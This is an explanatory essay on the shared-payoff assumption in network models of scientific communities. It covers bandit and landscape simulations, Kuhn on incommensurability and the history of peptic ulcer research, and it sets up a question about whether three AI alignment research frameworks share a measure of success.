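# The shared-payoff assumption in network models of science, and whether rival AI alignment frameworks meet it

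## Network models of science and three alignment frameworks

A network model of science is a simulation or theorem about how a research community learns. It represents scientists or laboratories as simple, linked agents who test options, see their neighbours' results and revise their beliefs. Philosophers of science have used these models since the 2000s to study how a community should divide its effort among rival theories. One of their best-known findings is that a community can do better when its members disagree for a while. This finding depends on the assumption that every agent judges every option by the same measure of success.

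AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend for them. Engineers train modern AI systems on data and feedback rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and a system can come out of training with aims that nobody chose and that are hard to detect from outside. Researchers disagree about how to approach this problem, and sometimes even about which concepts to use. Several groups therefore work within separate frameworks, or sets of concepts, problems and methods. Three of these are shard theory, natural abstractions and infra-Bayesianism. Whether this variety is the healthy kind that the network models recommend depends on whether the frameworks meet the shared-payoff assumption.

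### A community that learns by trying

Suppose twenty people have neighbouring allotments and all want as many good tomato plants as they can get. They can plant an old variety or a new one. Five in ten plants of the old variety crop well, and six in ten of the new, but none of the gardeners knows these figures. Each spring, every gardener plants whichever variety they currently think is better, and each autumn they tell each other how their plants did.

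Theorists call this kind of situation a bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". An agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown success rates, which it can learn only by trying them. The payoff is the measured success the agent gets from trying an option once. On the allotments, this is whether a plant crops well.

Now suppose the new variety has an unlucky first season and only four plants in ten do well. If all the gardeners hear about it, they all go back to the old variety, which gives about five in ten, just as they expect. Although they all responded sensibly to the results, they will keep growing the worse variety for good, because they could only discover their mistake by planting the new one again.

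Suppose instead that news travels slowly across the site, or that two or three of the gardeners are stubborn. Some gardeners then keep planting the new variety for a few more seasons, its record climbs towards six in ten, and the rest eventually switch. The gardeners who kept planting it were exploring, whether they meant to or not. Exploration means trying options whose merit is uncertain, so that the results can guide the whole community's later choices. If twenty gardeners grow twenty different crops only because they like different foods, the site has variety but no exploration, because the results don't guide anyone else's choices.

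The variety also has to end. A gardener loses a few good plants every season they grow the worse tomato, and one who never listens to anyone can't benefit from what the others have found out. The useful kind of variety is transient diversity, which lasts long enough to test the options and stops once the better one is known. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry*, a study that uses simulations of this kind, credits the term to the philosopher Kevin Zollman.

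*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* collects mechanisms that produce transient diversity at three levels: the psychology of individuals (people are slow to change what they do), the communication between them (messages get garbled) and the structure of the group (few people talk to each other). It argues that many seemingly different devices for improving a team's solutions all work by maintaining transient diversity. *Theory-choice* questions whether transient diversity is really the decisive factor in efficient inquiry. Slow communication in particular seems to help mainly when the problem is hard, for instance when the options are almost equally good.

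### The commensurable outcomes assumption

The commensurable outcomes assumption is that all agents score the results of all options on one shared scale. For example, gardeners on the allotments judge a plant by the same standard whoever grew it, so a gardener can use a neighbour's result as if it were her own.

Nearly all network models of science assume a shared payoff, though modellers do not always say so. Michelini and Osorio (2025) point out in *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?* that formal models of inquiry have given the whole community one fixed set of standards, the criteria by which researchers judge whether a result or an approach is good. The approaches then have an objective ranking, and a community succeeds to the extent that its members end up with one near the top. Two agents with the same evidence will agree on the value of each approach.

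Michelini and Osorio also argue that this assumption contributes a lot to the results. Because the agents share their standards, they tend to converge when they have the same information, so a community in which everybody hears everything can settle too quickly on an option that only looked good early on. Slowing the spread of information counters this problem, but it is much less clear that the problem exists in a community whose members want different things from an option.

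The shared-payoff assumption combines four conditions, each of which can fail separately. All four must hold for one group's results to guide another's choices.

The groups need a shared problem, meaning that the options they try are answers to the same question. If one gardener compares tomato varieties while her neighbour compares ways of keeping slugs off lettuce, she learns nothing about tomatoes from her neighbour's success. Both are trying to get more out of their plots, but that aim is too broad to make their options alternatives to each other.

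They also need shared observations, meaning that one group must be able to read the other's results. A gardener might grow both varieties and keep careful notes, but in a private system with entries like "new one strong, 7". The 7 could be a count of fruit, a weight or a mark out of ten, and if it is a mark, only he knows how he awards it. His neighbour can't use the notes, even though they contain exactly the information she wants.

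Shared scoring means that both sides agree which way a result counts. Suppose the new tomato variety gives heavy, watery fruit. A man who sells by the kilo and a woman who cooks for her family can agree on every fact about it, yet he counts it as a success and she counts it as a failure. If he recorded the taste as well as the weight, she can still score his observations again by her own standard. This is a good reason to keep reading and scoring separate, since a group that cannot use another group's verdicts may still be able to use its data.

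The last condition is timely feedback, meaning that results arrive while the choice is still open. Two neighbours want to plant the better of two kinds of walnut tree in the one spot between their plots, and they have to plant this winter. They agree on what a good walnut is and how to count a crop, but a walnut tree takes years to bear properly, and by the time anyone could compare the two kinds, a large tree will be standing there. This condition is about timing rather than a scale, but it belongs with the others because modellers also build it in, by having agents see each round of results before they make their next choice.

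In real research these conditions can hold to different degrees. Michelini and Osorio use an example from the philosophical literature in which climate scientists build some models to predict global averages and others to simulate how the climate of one region will change. Two scientists who model similar regions at the same level of precision will judge a model in nearly the same way. Scientists with different purposes may judge it differently, but they can still learn from each other's models and sometimes adopt them.

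The history of photosynthesis research shows the same thing over a longer period. The chemist Justus von Liebig proposed a model in 1843 because he wanted to increase crop yields, and Adolf Baeyer proposed another in 1870 because he wanted to explain the role of formaldehyde. Researchers treated both as valuable until the 1920s, and later researchers reworked parts of earlier models for their own purposes. Work done to one standard can clearly help people who hold another. But these researchers were reusing parts of models, and it is hard to see how they could have adopted a verdict about which model was best.

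### Incommensurability

Philosophers call this kind of problem incommensurability, from "incommensurable", meaning "having no common measure". *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the idea to Euclid's geometry, where no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, applied the word to scientific theories in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He claimed that scientists on opposite sides of a scientific revolution use different concepts and methods to address different problems, and so partly talk past each other.

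Kuhn's original notion of incommensurability was broad, and later commentators split it in two. One part, which they call taxonomic incommensurability, is a difference of vocabulary. In Ptolemy's astronomy "planet" included the sun but not the earth, while in Copernicus's it includes the earth but not the sun. The Copernican claim that the planets orbit the sun therefore makes no sense in Ptolemy's terms. Kuhn came to think that translation could not fix this, and that anyone who wants to understand both sides has to learn the second language and keep it separate from the first.

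The other part, methodological incommensurability, is a difference of standard. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as five marks of a good theory that scientists share. He argued that sharing these criteria does not settle which theory to choose, because they can conflict and even a single criterion can favor each theory in a different respect. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which the rival phlogiston theory had scarcely addressed. The phlogiston theory, on which burning bodies give off a special substance, could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Which theory was more accurate depended on which facts a chemist cared about most, and Kuhn held that chemists could differ about that without breaking any rule of good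 science.

Simplicity was also an ambiguous criterion for choosing between Copernicus and Ptolemy. Copernicus needed one circle to account for the broad pattern of a planet's movements and Ptolemy needed two, but calculating where a planet would be on a given night took about the same amount of work with either system.

Of the four conditions, a difference of vocabulary threatens shared observations and a difference of standard threatens shared scoring. Someone who learns the other side's language can read its results, but two people fluent in both languages may still disagree about whether a result is good. Kuhn also thought that a revolution changes the list of problems a theory has to solve, so the two sides may not share a problem either. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his theory because it did not explain why bodies attract each other, a question his successors stopped asking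 for a long time.

Kuhn's essay also gives an example of delayed feedback. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Before then, accuracy gave astronomers no reason to choose Copernicus's system, and Kuhn suggests that his work might have been forgotten if they had chosen by accuracy alone.

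None of this makes rival theories impossible to compare, as Kuhn said repeatedly. Paul Feyerabend, the philosopher who popularised the term in the same year, described how one experiment could decide between two incommensurable theories. His example was Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, which counted in favour of the theory that heat is the movement of atoms. So when the commensurable outcomes assumption fails, an agent cannot simply add a neighbour's score to her own, but she may still be able to compare the theories in other ways.

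Different standards are a very good source of variety, because people who want different things will look in different places. But Michelini and Osorio note that if each scientist ends up with an approach that suits only her own criteria, learning from the others may become pointless.

### The three frameworks

According to the overview *Shard Theory*, shard theory asks how the values a learner ends up with relate to the reinforcement it receives, meaning the events that strengthen some of its behaviour and weaken the rest. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, credits the account of how human values form to Quintin Pope and Alex Turner.

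Natural abstractions is a line of research, associated with John Wentworth, on whether very different minds, human and artificial, would summarise the world using the same concepts, such as "tree" or "temperature".

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning and decision. It addresses how an agent can be sure of acting reasonably well when the real world is more complicated than any hypothesis the agent can consider.

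Shard theory is about values, natural abstractions is about concepts, and infra-Bayesianism is about decisions under a certain kind of ignorance. All three belong to alignment research, so someone deciding where to put money or a career might ask which is doing best. They may be rival answers to one problem, or they may address separate problems in the same field. Do they share any measure of success, so that a good or bad result in one would give people working on the others a reason to change course? If they don't, what would have to change before their diversity counted as exploration?

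## How the shared payoff works in the bandit model

The bandit models in philosophy of science come from a model by two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, who wanted to know how people such as farmers and doctors learn from each other's experience. Zollman brought the model into philosophy in 2007 and published a second version in 2010, which used the slow acceptance of the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers as its example. Bala and Goyal state the shared-payoff assumption in one sentence, but their main result depends on it.

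### One round of the model

The simplest version has two methods. The agents all know that method A succeeds half the time. Method B is new and succeeds either six times in ten or four times in ten, but they don't know which. Each agent has a credence, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident she is that B is the better method. Every round has three steps.

1. Each agent picks the method that looks better to her. If her credence is c, she expects B to succeed at a rate of 0.6c + 0.4(1 − c), which is above 0.5 exactly when c is above 0.5.
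2. She tries that method a fixed number of times and counts the successes. The count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a weighted coin.
3. She looks at her own count and the counts of her neighbours, meaning the agents she has a link with, and revises her credence by Bayes's rule.

Bayes's rule is easiest to follow with odds. A credence of 0.4 that B is better means odds of 0.4 to 0.6, or about 0.67. A success with B is 1.5 times as likely if its true rate is 0.6 as if it is 0.4, so each success with B multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5. Trials of A don't change the odds, because A succeeds half the time either way. Once every credence has dropped below 0.5, everybody uses A, and the community is stuck because nobody produces new evidence about B.

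These agents are simpler than real researchers. They never use the method that looks worse just to learn about it, and they don't try to infer what a neighbour knows from her choices. *Learning from Neighbors* (Bala and Goyal 1996), the working-paper version of their article, makes both simplifications to keep the mathematics manageable. Zollman thought the first was also fairly realistic, because scientists are rewarded for present successes and each would rather leave the unpromising trials to someone else when several can watch each other's experiments.

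### Where the shared payoff enters

In Bala and Goyal's general version, an agent takes an action x and sees an outcome y. The chance of each outcome depends on the action and on the true state of the world, such as whether a new crop suits the region. The reward, r(x, y), depends only on the action and the outcome, so agents who take the same action and see the same outcome get the same reward. The paper also states this assumption in words: "We assume that individuals have the same preferences."

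The chance of each outcome does not depend on the agent either. A crop that is likely to yield well for one farmer is just as likely to yield well for another. The formula for revising beliefs therefore gives a neighbour's result the same weight as the agent's own. Assaad's *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (2025) describes the agents in bandit models as re-evaluating their neighbours' findings "as though they had produced them themselves".

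In this general version, agents use outcomes to revise their beliefs and rewards to choose what to do next. Agents with different rewards, such as the cook and the man who sells by the kilo, could therefore still learn from each other's outcomes.

The philosophers' version loses this distinction, because the only outcome an agent sees is a number of successes. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman says that the payoffs stand for experimental outcomes, and that the model suits people who are looking for the most effective theory, "however effectiveness is defined". Any definition will do, but all the agents have to use the same one, since a neighbour's count of successes is useful only to someone who would count the same things as successes.

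Bala and Goyal's best-known result follows from this. They call a society connected if a chain of neighbours leads from any agent to any other. In a connected society, every agent gets the same payoff in the long run, even though most agents never see each other's results.

The proof starts with two neighbours, Ann and Ben, where Ann can see Ben's results. If Ben uses one method forever, his long-run payoff is that method's true payoff, and Ann sees enough of his results to learn what it is. She would switch if it were higher than hers, so in the long run she does at least as well as Ben. The same holds for Ben and whoever he watches, and so on along the chain. Since a chain connects every agent to every other, everyone does at least as well as everyone else, so they all do equally well. Bala and Goyal (1998) conclude in *Learning from Neighbours* that if the methods have different payoffs,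 everybody ends up using the same one.

Ann's switch to Ben's method depends on the shared payoff. If Ben likes the results of his method and Ann would not, she can watch him do well for ever without any reason to copy him. Bala and Goyal report in a footnote that their results still hold in this case if the agents of each preference type form a connected society on their own. So if the cooks can all reach each other through other cooks, they will end up as well off as one another, and the same goes for the sellers. But the theorem no longer guarantees that the two groups will agree. Bala and Goyal (2001) later found, in *Conformism and Diversity Under Social Learning*, that whether a society settles on one technology depends crucially on how much its members' preferences differ.

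Even with a shared payoff, people can keep using different methods permanently, but only if the methods are equally good. Bala and Goyal studied two groups of equal size that start out preferring different methods with the same success rate. If the groups have few links between them, each may keep its own method permanently, because people linked to the other group still see more successes from their own. With a success rate of three in four, two groups of four people joined by a single link meet Bala and Goyal's condition for this. If everyone sees everyone's results, they all end up using the same method.

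Agents can also end up with equal payoffs that are all low. Bala and Goyal imagine an endless line of agents who each see the results of the person on either side and of five people whom everyone watches, called the Royal Family. Everyone mildly favours a new option, which is in fact better, so everyone tries it once. If all five members of the Royal Family fail, every agent sees five failures and at most three successes nearby, which is enough to make them all abandon the option permanently. With a success rate of 0.6 and starting credences between 0.5 and about 0.69, the chance of this is at least 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1%. The whole society then gives up the better option, even though an infinite number of people have just tried it and most of them succeeded. Without the Royal Family, the same society is certain to settle on the better option.

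### Too little information and too much conviction

To find out whether extra links also do harm in small groups, Zollman's 2007 paper starts with an example of four medical researchers. Their credences that a new treatment is better than the old one are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but each gets a mildly discouraging result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. The chance that both get such a result is 16%. Once all four have heard both results, their credences are about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, so nobody tries the new treatment again. If the most optimistic researcher had heard only her own result, her credence would have been about 0.56, and she would have done another experiment.

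Zollman then ran computer simulations of three kinds of network. In the cycle, the agents form a ring and each sees only its two neighbors. The wheel is a cycle with one agent whom everyone can see, and in the complete network everyone sees everyone. He gave the agents random credences, made the new method the better one, and ran each network 10,000 times. The cycle reached the right answer most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network was by far the fastest and the cycle the slowest.

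He got the same pattern when he tried every possible network of up to six agents. The more of the possible links a network had, the less often its agents found the better method. Part of the reason is that a densely linked group abandons the new method more easily. When only one agent was still using it, a complete network of six was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network of six to have nobody using it in the next round.

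In the 2010 version neither success rate is known, and the agents can consider any rate between 0 and 1 for each method. An agent's belief about a method works like a count of past successes and failures, and her estimate is the share of successes. An agent who starts with the equivalent of 4 successes and 4 failures and then sees 8 successes in 12 trials has 12 successes out of 20, so her estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6. An agent who starts with 400 of each is much harder to persuade, because the same trials raise her estimate only to about 0.502.

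When Zollman gave all the agents weak starting beliefs, the cycle again did best and the complete network worst. When he made those beliefs as strong as if they rested on thousands of trials, the order reversed and the complete network became the most reliable. Its agents no longer jumped to conclusions, because even many bad results could not change their beliefs quickly, and they received enough information to be persuaded eventually.

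Sparse networks of stubborn agents did badly, however. Their members started with strong opinions and received too little information to change them, and in many runs they still disagreed when the simulation stopped after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that limited information and extreme beliefs each help on their own, but together they maintain diversity indefinitely, so the community never converges on the truth. The simulations only show disagreement lasting 10,000 rounds, and agents with finite memories might still agree much later. Zollman thought 10,000 rounds of experiments was already so long that a community still divided by then had failed.

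The agents in this last case share a payoff, so they would all call the same result a success, but they still don't converge. A shared payoff makes it possible for one agent's results to correct another's beliefs, but the results also have to reach agents who are willing to change their minds.

### How hard the problem has to be

Zollman's case for sparse networks is narrower than it first looked. In his main simulations, the two methods had success rates of 0.5 and either 0.501 or 0.499. He wrote that the ranking of the three networks stayed the same for any setting of the parameters. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) compared the cycle with the complete network under many more settings, running the model at least 10,000 times for each.

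The cycle's advantage quickly disappeared as the methods became easier to tell apart. With ten agents each making 1,000 trials per round, the advantage was under 2% when the better method's success rate was 0.51, and there was none from 0.525 upwards. Larger groups also reduced the advantage. With 100 agents and a success rate of 0.501, the cycle found the better method in every run and the complete network in 99.12% of runs, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

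Smaller batches of trials had the opposite effect. An agent who tries a method ten times before reporting is more likely to get a misleading result than one who tries it a thousand times, and in a complete network everyone hears about it at once. Rosenstock and her colleagues concluded that fewer links help only when learning is hard, because the group is small, the batches are small or the methods are nearly equal. Otherwise, cutting links slows learning. They never found the complete network doing better than the cycle in this model, so the benefit of fewer links may persist at a size too small to detect.

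They also tested a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which agents sometimes try the method that looks worse. If the agents do this often enough, the complete network does better than the cycle, because the agents are exploring anyway and can use all the information they get. This advantage also shrinks when the problem is easier.

This weakens the advice that scientists should talk less to each other, but not the idea behind it. Rosenstock and colleagues say that a good outcome depends on transient diversity in all the models they discuss, but they think there are better ways to get it than hiding data. Researchers can be more stubborn or more willing to explore, or a field can require more evidence before it accepts or drops a theory. Everyone can then use all the results without settling on a theory too early.

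The new settings varied the size of the group, the amount of data and the gap between the methods. In all of them, a success for one agent was still a success for the others.

### When a neighbour's verdicts don't match

The numbers in the following example are an illustration made for this text, and don't come from a published simulation.

A gardener knows that her old tomato variety crops well half the time. The new variety crops well either six times in ten or four times in ten. She gives the higher rate a probability of 0.4, so she plans to stay with the old variety. Her neighbour grows ten plants of the new variety and reports that seven cropped well.

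If he judges plants exactly as she does, she can use his report in full. The seven successes and three failures leave a surplus of four, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5 to the power of 4, or about 5.06. Her odds go from 0.67 to about 3.4 and her credence rises to 0.77, so she plants the new variety.

Now suppose he sells his tomatoes by the kilo and she cooks hers, and his verdict on a plant would match hers only 75% of the time. If six in ten plants are good by her standard, he will call 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of them good. If four in ten are, he will call 45% good. Each success he reports is now only about 1.22 times (0.55/0.45) as likely in the first case as in the second. The likelihood ratio for the same report drops to about 2.23, and her credence rises only to 0.60.

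If his verdicts match hers half the time, he will call half the plants good no matter how many she would call good. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so her credence stays at 0.4.

| How often his verdict matches hers | Likelihood ratio of "seven in ten" | Her credence afterwards | What she plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.06 | 0.77 | New variety |
| 75% | 2.23 | 0.60 | New variety |
| 50% | 1 | 0.40 | Old variety |
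| 25% | 0.45 | 0.23 | Old variety |

In the last row, the neighbour who usually disagrees with her is still informative, because she can reverse his verdicts. A neighbour is useless to her only if his verdicts are unrelated to hers.

In the 75% case, she can make up for the mismatch with more data. He would have to grow about four times as many plants, on average, to give her the same weight of evidence, because his reports make the two possible success rates look like 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.6 and 0.4. Rosenstock and her colleagues found that a smaller gap is one of the things that make learning hard. In the 50% case, no number of plants is enough, and her credence would still be 0.4 after he had grown ten thousand.

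The example assumes that he misjudges good and bad plants equally often by her standard, and that she knows how often they agree. The second assumption matters a lot, because if she wrongly believes that he judges as she does, she will move to 0.77 because of a report that should not have moved her at all. Agents in the standard bandit model always take a neighbour's results at face value, and they are right to, because the modeller has given everyone the same payoff.

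She would not need the match rate if he reported weight and taste instead of verdicts. Assaad's simulations also suggest that it matters what people pass on. In these simulations, groups of ten agents shared their evidence, averaged their beliefs, or only told each other whether they believed a hypothesis. Sharing evidence or averaging beliefs generally improved accuracy, but groups that only stated their beliefs were generally less accurate than groups that did not communicate at all. Different standards can't explain this, because the agents were all looking for the same answer to the same question. They probably did worse because they counted a neighbour's opinion as new evidence each time he repeated it.

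### One height for each approach

Bandit models usually have two options, but a scientist may have thousands of approaches to choose from. Landscape models represent each approach as a location and its value as the height of the ground there. Agents move around looking for the highest point. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon used a landscape model in 2009 to study the division of labour in science.

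Huang (2023), in *Landscapes and Bandits*, explains how these models work with a 2019 example by Grim and colleagues, who arranged 2,000 possible solutions in a ring and gave each agent three step sizes, such as 1, 6 and 3. An agent with these steps first looks one place ahead. If the ground there is lower, she stays where she is and looks six places ahead. If the ground six places ahead is higher, she moves there and then looks three places ahead. She stops when none of her steps takes her any higher, so she may stop on a small hill when there is a much bigger one further round the ring.

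Here a group is diverse if its members have different step sizes. On rugged ground, where neighbouring solutions can have very different values, Grim and colleagues found that a team of randomly chosen agents did better than a team of the best individual performers. The best performers tended to have similar step sizes, so they searched fewer places. On smooth ground, the team of best performers did better.

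The agents search differently, but they all see the same height at each location. In one version of the model, they search at the same time, compare what they have found, and all start the next round from the best location. They can do this only because they agree about which location is best.

Huang argues that bandits and landscapes are versions of the same problem. A bandit has very few options, each of which takes many trials to evaluate, while a landscape has a great many options that each take only one visit. She combined the two in a model with many locations and uncertain readings of their height. The uncertainty often helped the group because it led the agents to explore more. Agents in this model can be wrong about a location's height, but each location has one true height, which is the same for everyone.

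## Peptic ulcer disease: two theories judged by how patients fared

Zollman's 2010 paper starts from a real case in which researchers seem to have dropped the better of two theories. A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. According to the acid theory, stomach acid eats into the lining, so doctors should reduce the acid. According to the bacterial theory, an infection damages the lining, so doctors should kill the bacteria. Both theories go back to the 1870s.

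In Zollman's account, the bacterial and acid theories of ulcers were both still under consideration when, in 1954, the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people. Palmer found no bacteria living there and attributed earlier sightings to contamination, but he hadn't used a silver stain, which shows these bacteria most clearly. Researchers largely gave up on the bacterial theory and worked on controlling acid for about thirty years. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success, but he couldn't publish his results and the authorities eventually fined him.

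Zollman doesn't blame individual scientists for this, because Palmer's study looked careful and they had good reason to believe it. He suggests the study was too influential. In his simulations, a well-connected group can abandon a good method after a few misleading results, and he thinks something similar happened here.

### The discovery of the bacteria

Robin Warren was a pathologist at the Royal Perth Hospital in Australia. In *The discovery and pathology of H pylori* (1999), he recalls that in June 1979 he noticed a blue line on the surface of a stomach sample and thought he could see bacteria in it. His colleagues didn't agree until he tried a silver stain. He later found the bacteria in almost half of the samples from the lower part of the stomach, always together with gastritis, an inflammation of the lining. Few people thought this mattered, because doctors did not consider most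 gastritis important.

Barry Marshall, a trainee gastroenterologist, joined Warren in 1981, and they studied 100 patients who had come for an endoscopy, in which a doctor looks into the stomach through a flexible tube. They reported in *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis* (1984) that 58 of the patients had the bacteria, including almost all of those with an ulcer or active gastritis. The journal delayed the paper for months because, Warren says, its editor could not find reviewers who believed it. A British expert on similar bacteria then had his own laboratory repeat the work on a small scale, and the journal published the paper unchanged.

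This still didn't show that the bacteria caused anything. Most people Warren spoke to thought the gastritis came first and the bacteria arrived afterwards. Marshall swallowed some of the bacteria, became ill with acute gastritis and cured himself. That was evidence that the bacteria could cause gastritis, but he did not develop an ulcer.

### Healing and relapse

Judged by whether ulcers healed within a few weeks, treatment based on the acid theory worked. *Cimetidine treatment of duodenal ulceration* (1978) reports a trial in which 85 patients took either cimetidine, a drug that suppresses stomach acid, or a placebo for six weeks. The ulcers healed in 84% of the patients on cimetidine and 38% of those on placebo.

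According to Zollman, speakers at a 1978 meeting of American gastroenterologists widely reported that acid-reducing drugs controlled ulcers without curing them, and that symptoms returned when patients stopped treatment. So a doctor who judged the drugs by healing could reach a quite different conclusion from one who judged them by relapse.

Marshall, Goodwin and colleagues (1988), in *Prospective double-blind trial of duodenal ulcer relapse after eradication of Campylobacter pylori*, measured both. (*Campylobacter pylori*, the bacterium that Warren had found, is now called *Helicobacter pylori*.) They recruited 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection, and randomly assigned each to one of four treatments. For eight weeks, 51 patients took cimetidine and the other 49 took a bismuth compound, which Marshall suspected of killing the bacteria. For the first ten days, some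 patients in each group also took the antibiotic tinidazole, while the rest took a placebo. After treatment ended, endoscopists who didn't know which drugs each patient had taken looked for ulcers in weeks 10, 22, 34 and 62.

Warren, a co-author, reprinted the full report in his 1999 collection. Its results by treatment were:

| Treatment | Patients | Ulcer healed at week 10 | Healed patients who relapsed within a year | Patients who healed and stayed well |
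|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cimetidine and placebo | 22 | 13 (59%) | 12 of 13 (92%) | 5% |
| Cimetidine and tinidazole | 29 | 22 (76%) | 18 of 22 (82%) | 14% |
| Bismuth and placebo | 22 | 15 (68%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 32% |
| Bismuth and tinidazole | 27 | 20 (74%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 56% |

At week 10 the treatments had similar results, and Marshall and colleagues did not claim that any of them healed ulcers better. If the trial had ended then, an acid researcher would have had no reason to change approach. A year later, more than half of the patients on bismuth and tinidazole had healed and stayed well, compared with one of the 22 on cimetidine alone.

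The difference was even clearer when the researchers sorted patients by whether the bacteria had gone. Ulcers healed in 92% of the patients who had lost the bacteria and 61% of those who still had them. Among patients whose ulcers healed, 5 of 24 (21%) relapsed if the bacteria were gone, compared with 37 of 44 (84%) if they were not.

Tinidazole with cimetidine got rid of the bacteria in only one of 29 patients, because the bacteria became resistant. A doctor who tested the bacterial theory with those two drugs, and didn't check whether the infection had cleared, would have concluded that antibiotics barely helped. The payoff in a trial measures how well a treatment works, and the theory behind a poor treatment can still be right.

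This evidence had two gaps. The investigators assigned the drugs at random but could not randomize who lost the bacteria, and the patients who lost them may have differed in other ways. Bismuth might also have protected the lining directly, in which case killing the bacteria would have been a side effect.

*Effect of ranitidine and amoxicillin plus metronidazole on the eradication of Helicobacter* (1993) reports a trial that avoided the bismuth problem by leaving the drug out. All 104 patients had recurrent duodenal ulcers and the infection, and all took ranitidine, another acid-suppressing drug. Half also took two antibiotics for 12 days, while the other half took identical-looking placebos. The infection cleared in 46 of the 52 patients on antibiotics and one of the 52 on placebo.

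After six weeks, the ulcers had healed in 92% of the antibiotic group and 75% of the placebo group. Over the following year, they returned in 4 of 50 patients who had taken antibiotics (8%) and 42 of 49 who had not (86%). Patients were randomly assigned to antibiotics or placebo, so this comparison doesn't depend on who lost the bacteria. The placebo group also received standard acid treatment, so its results were a fair test of how well that treatment worked over the year after it stopped.

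### Why both sides could accept relapse as the measure

Acid researchers were counting a returned ulcer as a failure, and trying to prevent it by keeping patients on the drug, before the bacterial side used relapse as a measure. In *Double-blind comparison of cimetidine and placebo in the maintenance of healing*, Bardhan, Saul and colleagues (1979) gave patients whose ulcers had healed, mostly on cimetidine, either more cimetidine or a placebo for six months. Four of the 29 patients on cimetidine relapsed, and the researchers concluded that the drug did not give complete immunity.

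Using this measure also didn't require believing that bacteria cause ulcers, because an endoscopist can see whether there is an ulcer without having a view on what caused it. The two theories led to different drug treatments, but with either treatment, patients wanted the ulcer to go away and not come back.

Researchers could still argue about how to count relapses. Professor Lam criticised the 1988 trial in the *Lancet*, partly because it counted any return of ulcer symptoms as a relapse. Marshall, Warren and Goodwin replied in a letter that they had treated patients as in normal practice, and that an ulcer was visible in 32 of the 43 patients who relapsed. They thought it unreasonable to call the other 11 successfully treated.

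Lam's objection cannot explain the result. Even if all 11 of those patients were still infected and none should have been counted as relapses, the relapse rate among infected patients would fall from 84% to 59%, which is still almost three times the rate among patients who had lost the bacteria.

The timing of the examination also mattered. Marshall and colleagues thought that cimetidine had done better in earlier trials because doctors examined patients who were still taking it. In their own trial, some ulcers could have healed by week 8 and returned by week 10. Both sides agreed that ulcers should heal and stay healed, but they also had to agree on when to examine patients.

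### Did Palmer's study do the damage?

The trials support the bacterial theory, but they don't show that Zollman was right about why researchers had dropped it. Šešelja and Straßer describe the usual history in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*: researchers pursued both theories in parallel until Palmer's study. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) tested that history in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* by searching the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study.

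They searched for English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953 and could analyse 162. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those listed them among other factors. The word "acid", or a word containing it, appeared in 145. They concluded that researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer published anything.

Radomski and colleagues found several other reasons why the bacterial theory might have lost support. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not repeat their results. Surgeons had some success by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. Many doctors also blamed stress, especially after a wave of ulcers among soldiers in the Second World War. Some thought several causes worked together, so the choice was never simply between acid and bacteria.

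The search covered only papers in English, most of them American, and it can't show when the decline began. But its results fit Warren's recollection that doctors throughout the century had learned that bacteria could not grow in a normal stomach because the acid would kill them.

If this is right, the ulcer case is a poor example of a community that went wrong because its members shared too much information. Radomski and colleagues think other examples will be hard to find. They also doubt that a flawed study would go unchallenged just because everyone had read it, since more readers means more people who might spot the flaw. Palmer had even cited a 1940 paper that warned about the choice of stain.

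Zollman does not appear to have replied. In his 2010 paper, though, he admits that guesses about how the ulcer case might have gone differently are "likely idle speculations", and he uses the case mainly to introduce a general problem. Radomski and colleagues accept that a model can show what is possible without matching a particular episode, but say it then gives no evidence about how dangerous close communication is in real science.

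The size of the difference in relapse rates is another reason to doubt Zollman's explanation. In his main simulations, the two methods had almost equal success rates. In the 1993 trial, 92% of patients given antibiotics went a year without a relapse, compared with 14% of those not given them. At those rates, three patients in a row staying well after antibiotics would be more than 250 times as likely if the drugs worked as if they added nothing. Rosenstock and her colleagues found that cutting links helps only when learning is hard, and it would have been easy to learn from a proper trial whether antibiotics worked. But hardly anyone was trying them, and a doctor who did could easily have picked one that failed to clear the infection.

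### The four conditions in the ulcer case

The two sides shared a problem once Marshall and Warren connected the bacteria with ulcers. Before that, Warren was studying gastritis, and a doctor who only wanted to cure ulcers had little reason to read about it.

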